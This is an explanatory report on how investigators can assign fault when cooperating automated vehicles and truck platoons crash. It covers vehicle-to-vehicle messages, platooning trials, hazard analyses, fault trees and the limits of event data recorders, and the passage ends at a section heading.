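# Assigning fault when cooperating automated vehicles crash together

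## How vehicles cooperate and what fault means

Cooperating automated vehicles exchange wireless messages and act on them. A truck may brake because the truck ahead has reported braking, or a car may drop back because a merging car has sent a request for space. When two such vehicles crash, the cause may lie in one of them, as in an ordinary collision, but it may also lie in the messages or in two designs that each work alone but fail together. Courts, insurers and investigators still have to decide who pays for the injuries and repairs, using methods developed for human drivers who each watched the road for themselves.

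### Safety messages

In vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication, vehicles send each other direct wireless messages about position, speed, braking or intended moves. The simplest kind is a routine broadcast. *TS 103 900* (2025), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, defines its format in Europe. Each message contains the time and the sender's position, motion, activated systems, dimensions, vehicle type and role in traffic. A vehicle sends one to ten messages a second to every receiver in direct radio range, and receivers do not pass them on. The American counterpart, the basic safety message, has much the same content and goes out about ten times a second.

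How often a European car transmits depends on how it moves. Bauder, Kubjatko and Schweiger (2023), in *Cooperative Awareness Messages' Generation Frequencies, Trigger Distributions, and Pseudonym Changes*, recorded three Volkswagen models on public roads around Ingolstadt. Under the rules for these messages, the car's software checks every tenth of a second and sends a new message if the car has travelled 4 metres, turned 4 degrees or changed speed by 0.5 metres a second since the last one. At 90 km/h a car covers 4 metres in 0.16 seconds, so it transmits at the 0.2-second check, which means it sends five messages a second and moves 5 metres between them. Sending ten a second requires a speed of 144 km/h or hard braking. In town the cars mostly sent two or three messages a second, and on the motorway they sent nearly all messages at a rate of five or ten a second.

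*Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (Häfner, Ott and Schmitt, 2023) explains that senders sign their messages with digital certificates, so a receiver can check that a message came from a legitimate vehicle or traffic light. The signature does not guarantee that the content is correct. Commercial satellite positioning, for example, can be off by 1 to 4 metres, so a car can sign a message that places it in the neighbouring lane.

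### Following by message

Ordinary adaptive cruise control measures the gap to the vehicle ahead, usually by radar, and adjusts the throttle and brake to maintain it. About 100,000 heavy trucks on US roads had it when the US Department of Transportation (2021) reviewed the technology, but the department judged that it lacked the coordination needed for very short gaps between large trucks. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds V2V messages from the vehicles ahead. *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage* (Mu, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) simulates a version in which the controller corrects errors in the gap and also responds directly to the acceleration of the vehicle in front. A message can report braking directly, whereas radar can detect it only once the gap has begun to shrink.

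A short calculation shows what that is worth. Take two trucks at 60 mph, or 27 metres a second, driving 15 metres apart. That is about the 50 feet that Lockridge (2018), in *How Truck Platooning Could Help Reduce Crashes*, gave for the closer platooning trials. If both brake equally hard and the follower starts later, it uses up a stretch of the gap equal to its speed times the delay:

gap used = speed × delay

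Suppose radar alone gives a delay of 0.8 seconds. The follower then needs 22 metres but has only 15, so it hits the leader. If a message cuts the delay to 0.3 seconds, the follower needs 8 metres and stops with 7 to spare. These delays are illustrative, and real ones vary with the sensors and brakes. Lockridge described a Volvo demonstration in which the vehicles stayed 132 feet (about 40 metres) apart, and at that distance either delay would have been harmless.

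So the 15-metre gap is safe only while messages are accurate and arrive on time. Even with perfect messages, the trucks may collide if the follower can't brake as hard as the leader. If the leader brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the follower, with a heavier load, manages only 5, the follower needs 12 more metres to stop. With the 8 metres lost to delay, that makes 20 metres, so the trucks collide. Each truck's brakes may be adequate for driving alone, but the follower's safety now depends on facts about the leader, which is why fault is harder to place here than in a normal rear-end crash.

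The follower must also use messages from the right vehicle. Because of the positioning errors, it could set its speed based on messages from a vehicle in the next lane. To prevent this, Mu and colleagues model software that compares the position and speed that radar measures for the vehicle ahead with those in nearby vehicles' messages, and accepts a match only after several consecutive agreements. They also simulate a follower that uses messages from a connected vehicle further up the line when the one directly ahead has no radio, which will usually be the case while few vehicles are connected.

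A platoon is a line of vehicles that follow each other closely, using vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) messages to coordinate their automated speed control. Trucking companies are interested mainly in saving fuel, since a truck close behind another meets less wind resistance. In the truck platooning that the US National Academies describe, every truck still has a human driver, and the system controls only acceleration and braking. Other systems also steer the following truck.

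### Negotiated manoeuvres and levels of automation

Cruise control uses messages about what a vehicle is doing now. Merging, overtaking and crossing a junction can call for agreement about what vehicles will do next. Häfner and colleagues set out four classes of cooperation from a standard by SAE International, an engineering standards body. A car joining a motorway in front of a truck shows the differences:

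| Class | What passes between the vehicles | The merge |
|---|---|---|
| A, status-sharing | Present position and speed | The car's software picks a gap from the truck's broadcasts |
| B, intent-sharing | Planned movements too | The truck also broadcasts the path it plans to take |
| C, agreement-seeking | Requests and responses | The car requests space and the truck's software accepts or declines |
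| D, prescriptive | Instructions | A traffic-management server directs both |

Agreement can be explicit or implicit. In an explicit protocol, every participant confirms the same manoeuvre before it starts. In an implicit one, a vehicle's software infers consent from another vehicle's behaviour. For example, a car might infer a truck's consent from a change in the truck's planned path. Explicit agreement is much more useful to an investigator because it provides terms to compare with what each vehicle did. An inference may have been wrong, for instance if the truck slowed for a reason unrelated to the car.

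A promise about the future is also harder to check than a report about the present. Radar can confirm a truck's reported position, but it can only help predict whether the truck will still be leaving room two seconds later. Häfner and colleagues consider a negotiation useful only if it finishes within about a second, before the traffic has changed much. In 2023, they knew of no peer-reviewed security study of negotiated manoeuvres and expected them to be deployed well after simple warnings.

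Who is driving depends on the level of automation, which SAE numbers from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, the human drives and must supervise throughout, even if the vehicle steers and brakes for long stretches. From level 3, an automated driving system (ADS) drives. The ADS is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while switched on. At level 3, a human must take over when the system requests it. At level 4, the system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop without human help, but it works only in certain places or conditions. A level 5 system would work wherever a human could drive. One platoon can mix levels, with a human driving the first truck and an ADS driving the second.

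### Cause, fault and liability

Cause, fault and liability are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. A cause is a factor that affected whether or how the crash happened. Fault is a failure to meet the applicable standard of conduct or design. Liability is a legal duty to pay for the harm, and it can exist without fault.

Imagine two trucks in a platoon, owned by different haulage companies. A deer runs out and the first truck brakes hard. The second brakes too late, swerves and injures a motorist in the next lane. Investigators find that the software company behind the second truck's cruise control had released an update without its usual tests, and that the update delayed the handling of braking messages by half a second.

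The first truck's braking was a cause, since the crash would not have happened without it, but braking for a deer was reasonable and the truck's owner is not at fault. The software company is at fault because it skipped tests that it should have run. Its delay was also a cause, and crashes nearly always have several. The motorist may still collect from neither the first truck's owner nor the software company. In a country where the law makes a vehicle's keeper pay regardless of fault, the second truck's owner is liable, even though it installed the update in good faith and could not have noticed the defect. That owner can then try to recover the money from the software company.

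A party can also be at fault without having caused the crash. If the first truck had a broken brake light, its owner broke a rule, but the second truck's cruise control was responding to radar and messages and would not have reacted any sooner if the light had worked. An investigator who looks for rule-breaking first may stop after finding the broken light and miss the update.

When Häfner and colleagues wrote, it was still an open question how the law should treat a vehicle that acts on another vehicle's messages. The nearest settled case they found was automated valet parking in Germany. In one type, equipment in the car park gives driving instructions that the car carries out. If an accident happens even though the car's manufacturer has met the official requirements, the provider of that equipment is liable. Two trucks from different makers that adjust to each other have no such clear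 source of instructions, and most protocols for negotiated manoeuvres leave the final decision with each vehicle.

### What is on the road in late 2026

Millions of cars now exchange V2V messages, mostly to warn a human driver. Juan Alamo, a safety engineer at Toyota, put the European total at 2.5 million equipped vehicles and around 3,000 roadside units, Traffic Technology Today reported in April 2026. Volkswagen alone has built more than two million. A message usually triggers a dashboard alert, but Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* also describes an optional assistant that can slow the car for the end of a traffic queue that is not yet visible. This assistant matters more for fault than the warnings do, because the car itself changes speed based on outside information. As recently as 2023, Häfner and colleagues wrote that no automated manoeuvre relied solely on received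 safety messages or the warnings they trigger.

Carmakers in China delivered 344,000 passenger cars with factory-fitted C-V2X in the first half of 2026, or 4.03 per cent of deliveries, according to 范 (2026) in *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X*, a report for the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. C-V2X is a family of vehicle radio standards derived from mobile-phone technology. A draft national standard would make such radios compulsory in new commercial coaches and trucks 25 months after it takes effect. The Indian government's draft rules go further and would require V2V in new vehicles of specified categories from 1 October 2028, according to Open Magazine's *Your Car Could Soon 'Talk' to Other Cars* (2026). Europe has no comparable mandate. The European Commission adopted rules in 2019, but the European Parliament and the Council objected, and the rules never entered into force. The Commission planned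 a study for a new attempt this year, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

Platoons are much rarer. Daimler and Volvo dropped their projects, the start-up Peloton closed in 2021, and its competitor Locomation sold its trucking business in 2023. *Truck Platoon in Operation on I-70* (Lockridge, 2025) recounts this history and describes the best-documented recent exception, a pair of trucks that began carrying freight between Columbus and Indianapolis in April 2025. The second truck steered, accelerated and braked automatically for parts of the trip, with professional drivers in both cabs. In its first three months the pair covered more than 2,700 miles in nearly 50 hours of platooning, according to DriveOhio (2025), the state's transport-technology office. That is far too little driving to estimate a crash rate. The project's slides,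 *Driving Change*, give May 2026 as the planned end date for the runs, and it is unclear whether the trucks have platooned since. The haulier, EASE Logistics, claims on its page *I-70 Truck Automation Corridor* that platoons using the same supplier's technology also work around the clock on short routes in farming, forestry and other industries, though it has an interest in the technology's success.

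The growth is in vehicles that drive alone. EASE itself now uses two cabless electric trucks on scheduled routes in Marysville, Ohio, each with a remote operator who can intervene (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Einride Driverless Electric Trucks Begin Daily Freight Operations in Ohio*, 2026). Autonomous trucks also haul freight for a customer in Texas (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas*, 2026), and Waymo runs driverless cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin (Walford, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans*, 2026). Having a common operator does not make such a fleet a platoon, and as far as the companies have described these services, no vehicle sets its speed by another's braking messages.

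A crash between two makers' vehicles that rely on each other's messages is therefore still unusual in late 2026. Most knowledge about handling such crashes comes from trials, simulations and crashes involving a single automated vehicle. The Chinese and Indian drafts would put compatible radios into vehicles from many manufacturers within a few years, so methods for assigning fault need to be ready before the cases arise.

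### The order of work

Whoever investigates such a case should start by listing everything that could have failed, in either vehicle or in the link between them, because the list determines which records to request. The investigator should secure those records quickly, before the vehicles or their owners overwrite them. Each vehicle has its own clock, so the investigator must put both sets of records on one timeline before concluding which vehicle braked first. The investigator also needs this timeline to test causes, by asking whether the crash would still have happened without a given failure. The next step is to judge the conduct of each vehicle and company against the standard that applied to it. The injured person should then be compensated before the companies divide the loss among themselves, so that the person does not have to wait for them to finish arguing.

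## Listing the possible failures: evidence from platooning trials and automated fleets

Most failures that engineers have found or foreseen in cooperating vehicles fall into seven kinds: a false message, a late or lost message, a correct message that is misread, brakes weaker than declared, a bad handover to the driver, designs with conflicting assumptions, and outside interference.

### Messages that are false, late or misread

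A vehicle may send an incorrect message. Hussain, Ali and Hong (2023), in *Securing Safety in Collaborative Cyber-Physical Systems through Fault Criticality Analysis*, give the example of a platoon leader that sends its followers a wrong command to accelerate, after which the vehicles may collide. A software error can cause this without anyone intending it, and the digital signature on the message will still be valid.

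A true message may also arrive late or not at all. Polinori, Rice and Monfalcone (2021), in *Hazard Analysis of Concept Heavy-Truck Platooning Systems*, consider a radio link that drops while trucks are platooning. The system may then switch off, and the driver has to brake at a following distance set for a computer's reaction time. A late message can do the same damage, and the delay is harder to detect afterwards because a log that shows only that the message arrived will look normal.

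Software can also receive a correct message and handle it wrongly. Polinori and colleagues give the example of a truck that acts on a lower-priority message before a higher-priority one. If the first reports a small change of speed and the second reports emergency braking, the following truck loses time it needs to brake, even though both messages were accurate and arrived on time.

### Brakes, drivers and outsiders

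A truck may brake less hard than it has declared, or than its partner's software assumes. Tyres are a common cause, because two identical trucks can differ in grip after a year if their owners maintain them differently. Polinori and colleagues list tyre wear, brake maintenance and load as separate hazards. Californian researchers tested coordinated emergency braking with different loads, at low and high speeds, but *Truck Platooning Testing Allowed Under Assembly Bill 1671*, a report by the state's transport department (Caltrans), describes those tests as limited.

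The driver of a following truck sees mostly the back of the trailer ahead. Polinori and colleagues warn that if the platoon also steers itself, this driver may come to depend entirely on the truck in front and be unprepared to take over in an emergency. Even when the software hands back control as designed, the driver may have no time to use it.

Outsiders can endanger a platoon by accident or on purpose. A motorcyclist who does not realise that two trucks are linked may move into the gap between them. In the worst case that Polinori and colleagues consider, an attacker who breaks into a following truck's communications could take control of the truck and crash it.

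### Two designs that do not fit together

Conflicting designs are the hardest failure to picture, since nothing is broken. One such conflict ended a US government trial before its road test could begin. Caltrans' *FHWA Truck Platooning Early Deployment Assessment Phase 2* describes the plan for the trial, which the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) had backed. Up to three trucks would drive in a platoon every week for 50 weeks, and another truck would drive alone for comparison. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, would adapt a cooperative cruise control that they had already built into three Volvo trucks. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) For Partially Automated Truck Platooning* (Shladover, Lu and colleagues, 2018) reports on that earlier work.

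Caltrans' *Truck Platooning Early Deployment Assessment Phase 2* (2023) reports that the cruise control lost command of the engine whenever the driver or the software applied the main brakes. The driver then had to switch the cruise control back on. Volvo's ordinary adaptive cruise control works the same way. The problem arose because Volvo did not accept the researchers' earlier way of controlling the truck, so they switched to one that Volvo preferred on safety grounds.

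Switching off automated control whenever the main brakes are used is a sensible precaution for a truck driving alone, because a driver who brakes probably wants to take control. In a platoon it is a serious obstacle, because the follower has to slow down and speed up with the leader, and every use of the main brakes would interrupt the cooperation.

To change this, Volvo would have had to develop new hardware or software closely with Bendix, which supplied the brakes' electronic control unit. The team spent a year looking for a solution and shipped a truck to Volvo's US base in Greensboro. FHWA then stopped the project, mainly because of the delay. The team had shown the basic system to an independent evaluator but had not tested coordinated emergency braking on the track.

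If trucks like these had crashed, an investigator could have cleared every component. The brake unit and the cruise control would both have worked as designed, and the researchers' software might have sent all the right commands. Any fault would have been in the decision to combine them. Caltrans called such problems "subtle, difficult to isolate and identify" and advised future projects to use a hazard analysis to expose inconsistent assumptions. These problems arose with one make of truck, whose manufacturer was helping. With two competing manufacturers, there would be more assumptions to compare, and the companies would be less willing to share them.

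### How one failure leads to another

The seven kinds of failure often occur in sequence. For example, a lost message makes the system switch off, the driver is not ready to take over, and the truck hits the one ahead. An investigator who finds that the driver was not ready has found one possible cause and should still look for the lost message.

Hussain and colleagues offer a way to keep track of such chains. They rank each fault by how likely it is and by how many other faults it can set off, including faults in other vehicles. They then rank it again with a safeguard in place to see whether the safeguard is strong enough. In their simulation, the platoon crashed much less often once it had safeguards against the ranked faults. That is encouraging for designers, though a simulation can include only faults that somebody has thought of. An investigator can use the ranking to work backwards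 from the fault that ended in the crash to the earlier faults that could have set it off.

### The US hazard analysis

Polinori and colleagues at the research institute Battelle compiled the fullest public list of what can go wrong in a truck platoon. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, commissioned the work, and Volvo, SAE International and the brake maker WABCO were subcontractors. When the team began, it found no published safety analysis of a truck platooning system. Manufacturers kept their designs secret, so the team invented two "reference" systems that resembled products under development.

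One of the two platooning systems has two trucks. The follower controls its own speed while its driver steers, which makes it level 1 automation. The other system has three trucks, and the two followers also steer themselves along the leader's path, which makes it level 2. In both systems, the lead driver drives normally and oversees the platoon, while every following driver must stay fully attentive. The team assumed steady motorway driving in a platoon that had already formed. The analysis therefore largely excludes crashes that happen while trucks are joining, although the gaps between trucks are changing then.

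The team listed more than 50 hazards, took comments from truckers, vehicle inspectors and engineers, and scored each hazard under the car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262. The standard asks how badly people could be hurt (1 to 3), how often the situation arises (1 to 4) and how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm (1 to 3). It gives the result in a table, but simple addition produces the same answer:

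severity + exposure + difficulty of control = total

A total of 10 gives the highest risk class, D. Nine gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower needs only normal quality management. The motorcycle that cuts in between two trucks scores 3 for severity, 2 for exposure and 3 for difficulty of control, for a total of 8, which is class B. The team then proposed safeguards, such as a flashing light to show that the trucks are platooning, better sensors and driver training. These lower the difficulty of control to 2 and the hazard to class A.

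Eight hazards stayed in class A or B even with safeguards:

| Hazard | System | Before safeguards | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected debris on the road | Both | C | B |
| Lead driver swerves to avoid something | Three trucks | B | B |
| Traffic stops unexpectedly | Both | B | A |
| Tyre wear differs between the trucks | Both | B | A |
| Cyber-attack on a follower's communications | Both | B | A |
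| Motorcycle cuts in | Both | B | A |
| Leader loses steering control | Two trucks | A | A |
| Follower loses steering control | Three trucks | A | A |

Debris and stopped traffic endanger any truck, and the short gaps between trucks in a platoon increase the danger. Swerving is a hazard more specific to platoons. A lead driver may steer around an obstacle when there is room for only one truck to do so, and the two trucks behind then automatically follow the same path.

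An investigator should not treat these eight hazards as the only serious ones. Polinori and colleagues say that their scores are subjective, and some of the published classes do not match the scores. Debris, for instance, scores 2 + 2 + 2 after safeguards. The total of 6 is below class A, yet they put it in class B. Rating a hazard too low is more worrying. A following driver who takes risks to stay with the platoon still scores 3 + 2 + 3 after safeguards, which should mean class B, but they give this hazard the lowest class and leave it out of the top eight. Two others, a follower that cannot detect worn lane markings and a leader that drifts too close to barriers, total 7 and should have stayed in class A.

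The safeguards also depend heavily on the driver. For most hazards, the analysis includes the instruction that the driver must be prepared to take over and brake. But Polinori and colleagues warn that a following driver may not have enough time to react if the leader brakes suddenly and a malfunction makes the system hand over control. Hazards with reassuring scores may therefore be less well controlled than they look. For example, the team rates a lost radio link in the lowest class after safeguards, but one of those safeguards is the driver. A driverless following truck would lack that safeguard, and the team cautions that its analysis may not fully apply to higher levels of automation.

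### One fault tree from top to bottom

For four of the hazards the team drew fault trees. A fault tree starts with an accident and works down through its possible causes until it reaches individual parts and errors. The tree for an unexpected stop in traffic looks like this, with one of its four main branches followed to the end:

- The following truck crashes into the leader when traffic stops.
  - The trucks did not keep a safe distance.
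    - The leader's communication system failed.
    - The collision mitigation system failed.
    - The follower's communication system failed.
    - The follower received the command to change speed but did not act on it.
      - The command never reached the control unit.
      - The control unit's hardware failed.
      - The engine management system failed.
      - The brake system failed.
        - The brake software failed.
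        - The brakes at the wheels failed.

An investigator can use the tree to ask in turn whether the leader sent the command, whether the follower received it, whether it reached the control unit, and whether the brakes responded. If the records show that the command reached the control unit but the brakes did not respond, the investigator can narrow the search to the brakes and their software.

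The tree also shows a weakness in the backup. The collision mitigation system detects the vehicle ahead by radar and can brake if the gap becomes too short, so it should protect the follower when a message fails. But it relies on the same engine controls and brakes as the cooperative system. Brake failure therefore appears on two of the four branches, and one worn brake can make both systems fail. Polinori and colleagues judged a failure of collision mitigation to be one of the two most critical events in their trees. The other was operation by poorly trained drivers, which they considered much harder to test for because drivers can meet an almost endless variety of situations.

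Every event at the bottom of this tree is a part that broke or software that failed to do something. The tree leaves out messages with false content, messages that arrive too late, and brakes that work perfectly but are weaker than the leader's. The longer hazard list does include corrupted braking commands and differences in load and tyres, so an investigator needs both the list and the tree. The team had no failure rates for real components, so the tree gives no probabilities, and an investigator can use it to identify possible faults but not to judge which is most likely.

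### Motorists and the gap

The other FHWA project, which ran from September 2017 to July 2023, dealt with the people around the trucks. FHWA's *Human Factors Issues Related to Truck Platooning Operations* (2024) reports a survey, a laboratory study of warning signs and two driving-simulator experiments. No trucks platooned on a road for these experiments. In one of them, drivers joined a simulated motorway beside a platoon of two or three trucks. The gaps were 0.6, 0.9 or 1.2 seconds, or about 15, 22 and 30 metres at the 55 mph speed limit. This is the share of drivers who cut in between the trucks as they joined:

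| Gap | Two trucks | Three trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 seconds | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 seconds | 17% | 58% |
| 1.2 seconds | 33% | 67% |

In the researchers' statistical model, the odds that a driver would cut in rather than stay behind were 9.6 times as high with a three-truck platoon as with a two-truck one. Drivers who cut into a three-truck platoon chose the space between the second and third trucks about 73 per cent of the time. The pattern across gaps looks just as strong in the table, but it was not statistically significant. The groups were probably small, since the percentages all fit groups of 12.

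If the pattern is real, a platoon operator who widens the gaps to give the trucks more time to brake also makes it more likely that cars will cut in. FHWA found that no combination of gap and platoon length reduced risk everywhere. With three trucks 0.6 seconds apart, no driver cut in while joining the motorway, but drivers already on it spent more time in the inner lane than they did with wider gaps. The researchers regarded this as risky because it could lead to more lane changes.

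The experiment cannot show how often a cut-in leads to a crash, because its analysis excluded collisions, but it is relevant to the motorist's share of the blame. As FHWA points out, a driver cannot tell that several trucks are travelling as a platoon. In the other simulator experiment, electronic roadside signs seemed to discourage risky driving more than signs on the trucks did. A motorist who ignored such a sign would be easier to fault than one who saw only two trucks driving close together.

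FHWA had also tried cut-ins with real trucks. In a short demonstration on Interstate 66 in Virginia in 2017, a car moved as planned into the gap between platooning trucks. The truck behind slowed automatically to restore its distance, then closed up again after the car left. The system could handle this planned cut-in, but a motorist in a hurry may leave much less room.

### What the road trials found

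Several trials put linked trucks into real traffic. FHWA's review supplies the details of KONVOI and Peloton:

| Trial | Trucks in platoon | Gap | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| KONVOI, Germany, 2005–2009 | 4 | 10 m | More than 4,800 km in 9 days |
| Peloton, US, from 2015 | 2 | 12–15 m | More than 24,000 km |
| MAN and DB Schenker, Germany, from 2018 | 2 | 15–21 m | 35,000 km in seven months |
| HelmUK, Britain, 2017–2022 | 3 | 12–24 m | Road trial within a five-year project |

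The German trial by the truck maker MAN and the haulier DB Schenker came closest to ordinary freight work. According to Deutsche Bahn's *Projektbericht* (2019), it was the first in the world to use professional truck drivers instead of test drivers. Transport Engineer's *Platooning positives results of first pilot reveal great potential* gives the route as the A9 motorway between Munich and Nuremberg. The system ran smoothly 98 per cent of the time, and drivers had to intervene only once every 2,000 kilometres, according to MAN Truck & Bus' *Platooning in the logistics industry*. That rate implies 17 or 18 interventions over the whole trial.

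Totals like these are of limited use for identifying who may be at fault, because a lost link, a car cutting in and a driver's change of mind can all interrupt smooth running but implicate different parties. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2023) evaluated a trial in the Netherlands more usefully, analysing cut-ins separately from free driving and ordinary car-following.

In HelmUK, three trucks built by DAF drove 0.5 to 1 second apart, at about 53 mph. Junctions were the main difficulty. Transport News reported that the trucks could not safely stay in a platoon through almost half of them, and that this was the main reason the trial saved only 0.5 per cent of fuel. TRL, the transport research company that worked on the trial, concludes in *HelmUK* that platooning was as safe as ordinary adaptive cruise control, provided that somebody manages the risk from merging vehicles. That condition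 is important, because although nobody in the simulator cut into gaps as short as HelmUK's shortest, many cut into gaps as long as its longest. National Highways, the public company that runs England's main roads and commissioned the trial, recommended in its *HelmUK final report* that the authorities consider regulating short gaps at junctions.

The MAN and HelmUK trials each used one make of truck, so neither could reveal much about conflicts between makers. The European project ENSEMBLE set out to put trucks from several makers in one platoon. *No near term case for UK truck convoys*, in Transport Engineer, reports that, according to the HelmUK team, ENSEMBLE proved cooperative cruise control and cooperative collision avoidance across multiple manufacturers. This is important evidence that different makes can work together, but it does not show how they behave when one of them sends a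 false message or brakes badly.

### Responsibility and collisions in the trials

In the trials, a human driver in each truck was responsible for watching the road. Polinori and colleagues divide duties the same way for their reference systems. The lead driver is responsible for driving the first truck and overseeing the platoon, and each following driver remains responsible for monitoring speed and distance.

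This leaves open who pays if a false message leaves an attentive driver half a second to react. The MAN and HelmUK trials each used trucks from a single maker, so there was no second manufacturer to dispute the cause of a crash. A commercial platoon with trucks from two makers and two hauliers would need an agreement on these points before it set off.

Joanna White of National Highways said that the HelmUK trial "was carried out safely", as quoted in Highways News' *World-first platooning trial finds technology is safe*. A serious crash during the trial is therefore very unlikely, though her statement does not quite rule out a minor one. MAN's figures count driver interventions, and a driver may intervene simply to let another vehicle merge.

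Even a crash-free record over such distances would not prove that crashes are rare. By a common statistical rule, if no event has occurred over a given distance, the true rate could still be as high as three events in that distance. For 35,000 kilometres without a crash, that allows up to one crash every 12,000 kilometres, which would be a very high rate for a haulier. The trials are therefore good evidence that platooning can work in traffic, but only weak evidence of how often it ends in a collision.

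### After the trials

Platooning saved too little fuel in the HelmUK trial to persuade hauliers to adopt it, Highways Magazine reported in *Platooning trial comes short*. National Highways strongly recommended using the underlying systems at normal following distances instead, where they could improve safety without the risks of a short gap.

In the ATLAS-L4 project, MAN went on to develop driverless trucks that travel between logistics centres. Sebastian Völl, the project's coordinator at MAN, said the results were feeding into the development of trucks for series production (TUM, *ATLAS-L4 funding project draws a successful balance sheet*). If nobody is in the cab of such a truck, an investigator can rule out a bad handover but has no witness there who might have noticed a lost link or a car cutting in.

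### Fleets with a central dispatcher

Driverless vehicles have collided with each other since at least 2007, when two cars crashed in a competition. More recent cases come from private sites where a central system directs all the vehicles. Autonomous haul trucks collided at two iron-ore mines in Western Australia, Christmas Creek and Jimblebar, in 2019. Robots collided in the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London, in 2021.

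A centrally controlled fleet can fail in a way that a platoon cannot, because its dispatching system might send two machines into the same space or use an outdated position for one of them. But a collision does not show that the dispatching system failed. A truck can receive a correct instruction and slide on a wet road, and a robot can stop in the wrong place because of a worn wheel. As in a platoon, an investigator has to compare the instruction with what the machine did.

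Records should be easier to find on these sites, since one operator usually controls the machines, the network and the place where they crashed. On a public road, two hauliers, two truck makers and their suppliers may each hold some of the evidence, and any of them may be at fault.

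## Securing the data each vehicle keeps

An automated vehicle may hold two kinds of crash record. An event data recorder (EDR) stores a few seconds of vehicle data around an impact, and nearly all new cars have one. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) logs what the automated driving system did and when it was in control, and it will become common only as new rules take effect. Regulators designed both mainly around single vehicles, so the messages two vehicles exchange may not be saved anywhere. Driving a vehicle again after a crash also erases some records.

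### What a car's recorder contains

Many countries, inside and outside Europe, apply vehicle rules negotiated at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). One of these, *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), sets the minimum requirements for event data recorders (EDRs) in cars and vans. For the last five seconds before a crash, the recorder must store the car's speed, acceleration and steering twice a second, along with the use of the accelerator and brake pedals. It must also store whether systems such as anti-lock brakes, automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control were active. Once the impact begins, it must store the change in speed 100 times a second for up to a quarter of a second.

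This list assumes a human driver. The brake entry shows whether someone pressed the pedal, so it may read "off" while software is braking the car hard. An investigator then has to work out the braking from the acceleration figures. The adaptive cruise control entry can show that the system was controlling the car, but not whether it was responding to radar or to a message.

Two readings a second are also too few for vehicles that follow each other closely. At 27 metres a second, a car travels 13.5 metres between readings, nearly all of a 15-metre gap. If a faulty update delays braking by half a second, as in the example of the deer, the delay could fall between two readings and go unrecorded. The time labels are imprecise too. A reading marked "one second before" may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before time zero (the moment from which the recorder counts) and time zero itself.

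### When the recorder saves a crash

While the car is moving, the EDR holds the latest readings in temporary memory and keeps replacing them. It saves them permanently only when triggered, mainly by a change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, either lengthways or sideways. It also saves them when an airbag or another single-use restraint fires, or when a system that protects pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet, activates.

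A change of 8 km/h in 150 milliseconds is an average deceleration of about 15 metres per second squared. Emergency braking on a dry road reaches roughly 8 to 10, so braking alone won't trigger the recorder. Unfortunately, neither will many light collisions. The change in one vehicle's speed depends on how fast the two were closing, on their masses and on how much they bounce apart:

change in speed = closing speed × (1 + bounce) × other vehicle's mass ÷ combined mass

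Bounce is 0 if the vehicles stay together and 1 if they spring apart as fast as they met. Suppose two cars of equal mass touch at a closing speed of 1.5 metres a second, or 5.4 km/h, and stay together. Each changes speed by 0.75 metres a second, or 2.7 km/h, about a third of the change needed to trigger a recording. Hard braking during the contact could take another 4.3 km/h off the following car's speed, but the total of 7 km/h would still be too small to trigger one. The following car might reach the threshold if it braked hard and touched a much heavier vehicle. Without braking or bounce, two cars of equal mass need a closing speed of more than 16 km/h to trigger a recording.

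This gap in the rule matters more for platoons than for ordinary traffic. Vehicles in a platoon travel at almost the same speed, so their first contact may be gentle, and the serious harm may come when one of them swerves. If a car hits a barrier three seconds after the first contact, that impact triggers the EDR, and the five seconds of data it saves will include the first contact, though perhaps only as a small dip in speed. If the car hits nothing else, the EDR keeps no record of the collision.

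Time zero has a much lower threshold than the trigger. In cars whose crash-detection software runs continuously, it is the first point in a 20-millisecond interval in which the car's forward speed changes by more than 0.8 km/h. For sideways movement, the interval is 5 milliseconds. Other cars use the moment the airbag software starts running. Two cars in the same collision can therefore start counting at different moments, which makes their records harder to compare.

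### Locked records and missing dates

The EDR's permanent memory must have room for at least three events. The recorder locks an event if a single-use restraint fires or a pedestrian-protection system activates, and later events can't overwrite it. In a car that has no single-use restraint for frontal crashes, the recorder locks a frontal impact if it changes the car's speed by more than 25 km/h within 150 milliseconds. When the memory is full, new events overwrite unlocked ones, normally starting with the oldest.

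Suppose a car loses 12 km/h in a collision and its airbags do not fire. The EDR saves the event but does not lock it, so if the owner keeps driving, a few more knocks could erase the only record of the first collision. A power cut will not erase it, and the regulation forbids any way of switching the recorder off, so the main danger is continued use. The investigator should ask the owner to park the car until somebody has copied the data.

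The regulation also excludes the date, time and location of the crash, the vehicle's identification number and any information about the driver. A download may prove that a car was doing 80 km/h when it hit something without proving where or when. The EDR does store how many times the car had been switched on by the time of the crash, and the download includes the current count. If the two counts differ by one, someone has switched the car on only once since the recorded crash, so the record almost certainly belongs to the latest crash.

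People expect an automated vehicle to record far more than the UN minimum for an EDR. Balcombe (2021) presented a survey about an imagined collision in which an empty self-driving vehicle hits a girl called Molly and nobody sees it happen. Ninety-nine per cent of respondents expected the vehicle to record the time of the collision, and the same percentage expected it to record the location. Ninety-six per cent expected a record of whether the vehicle had detected her. An EDR that meets only the UN minimum provides none of this information.

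Regulators are working on a new version of Regulation 160. In March 2026 the UN working group on recorders chose ten readings a second instead of two, despite manufacturers' objections to the burden, according to meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

### Longer recordings in the United States

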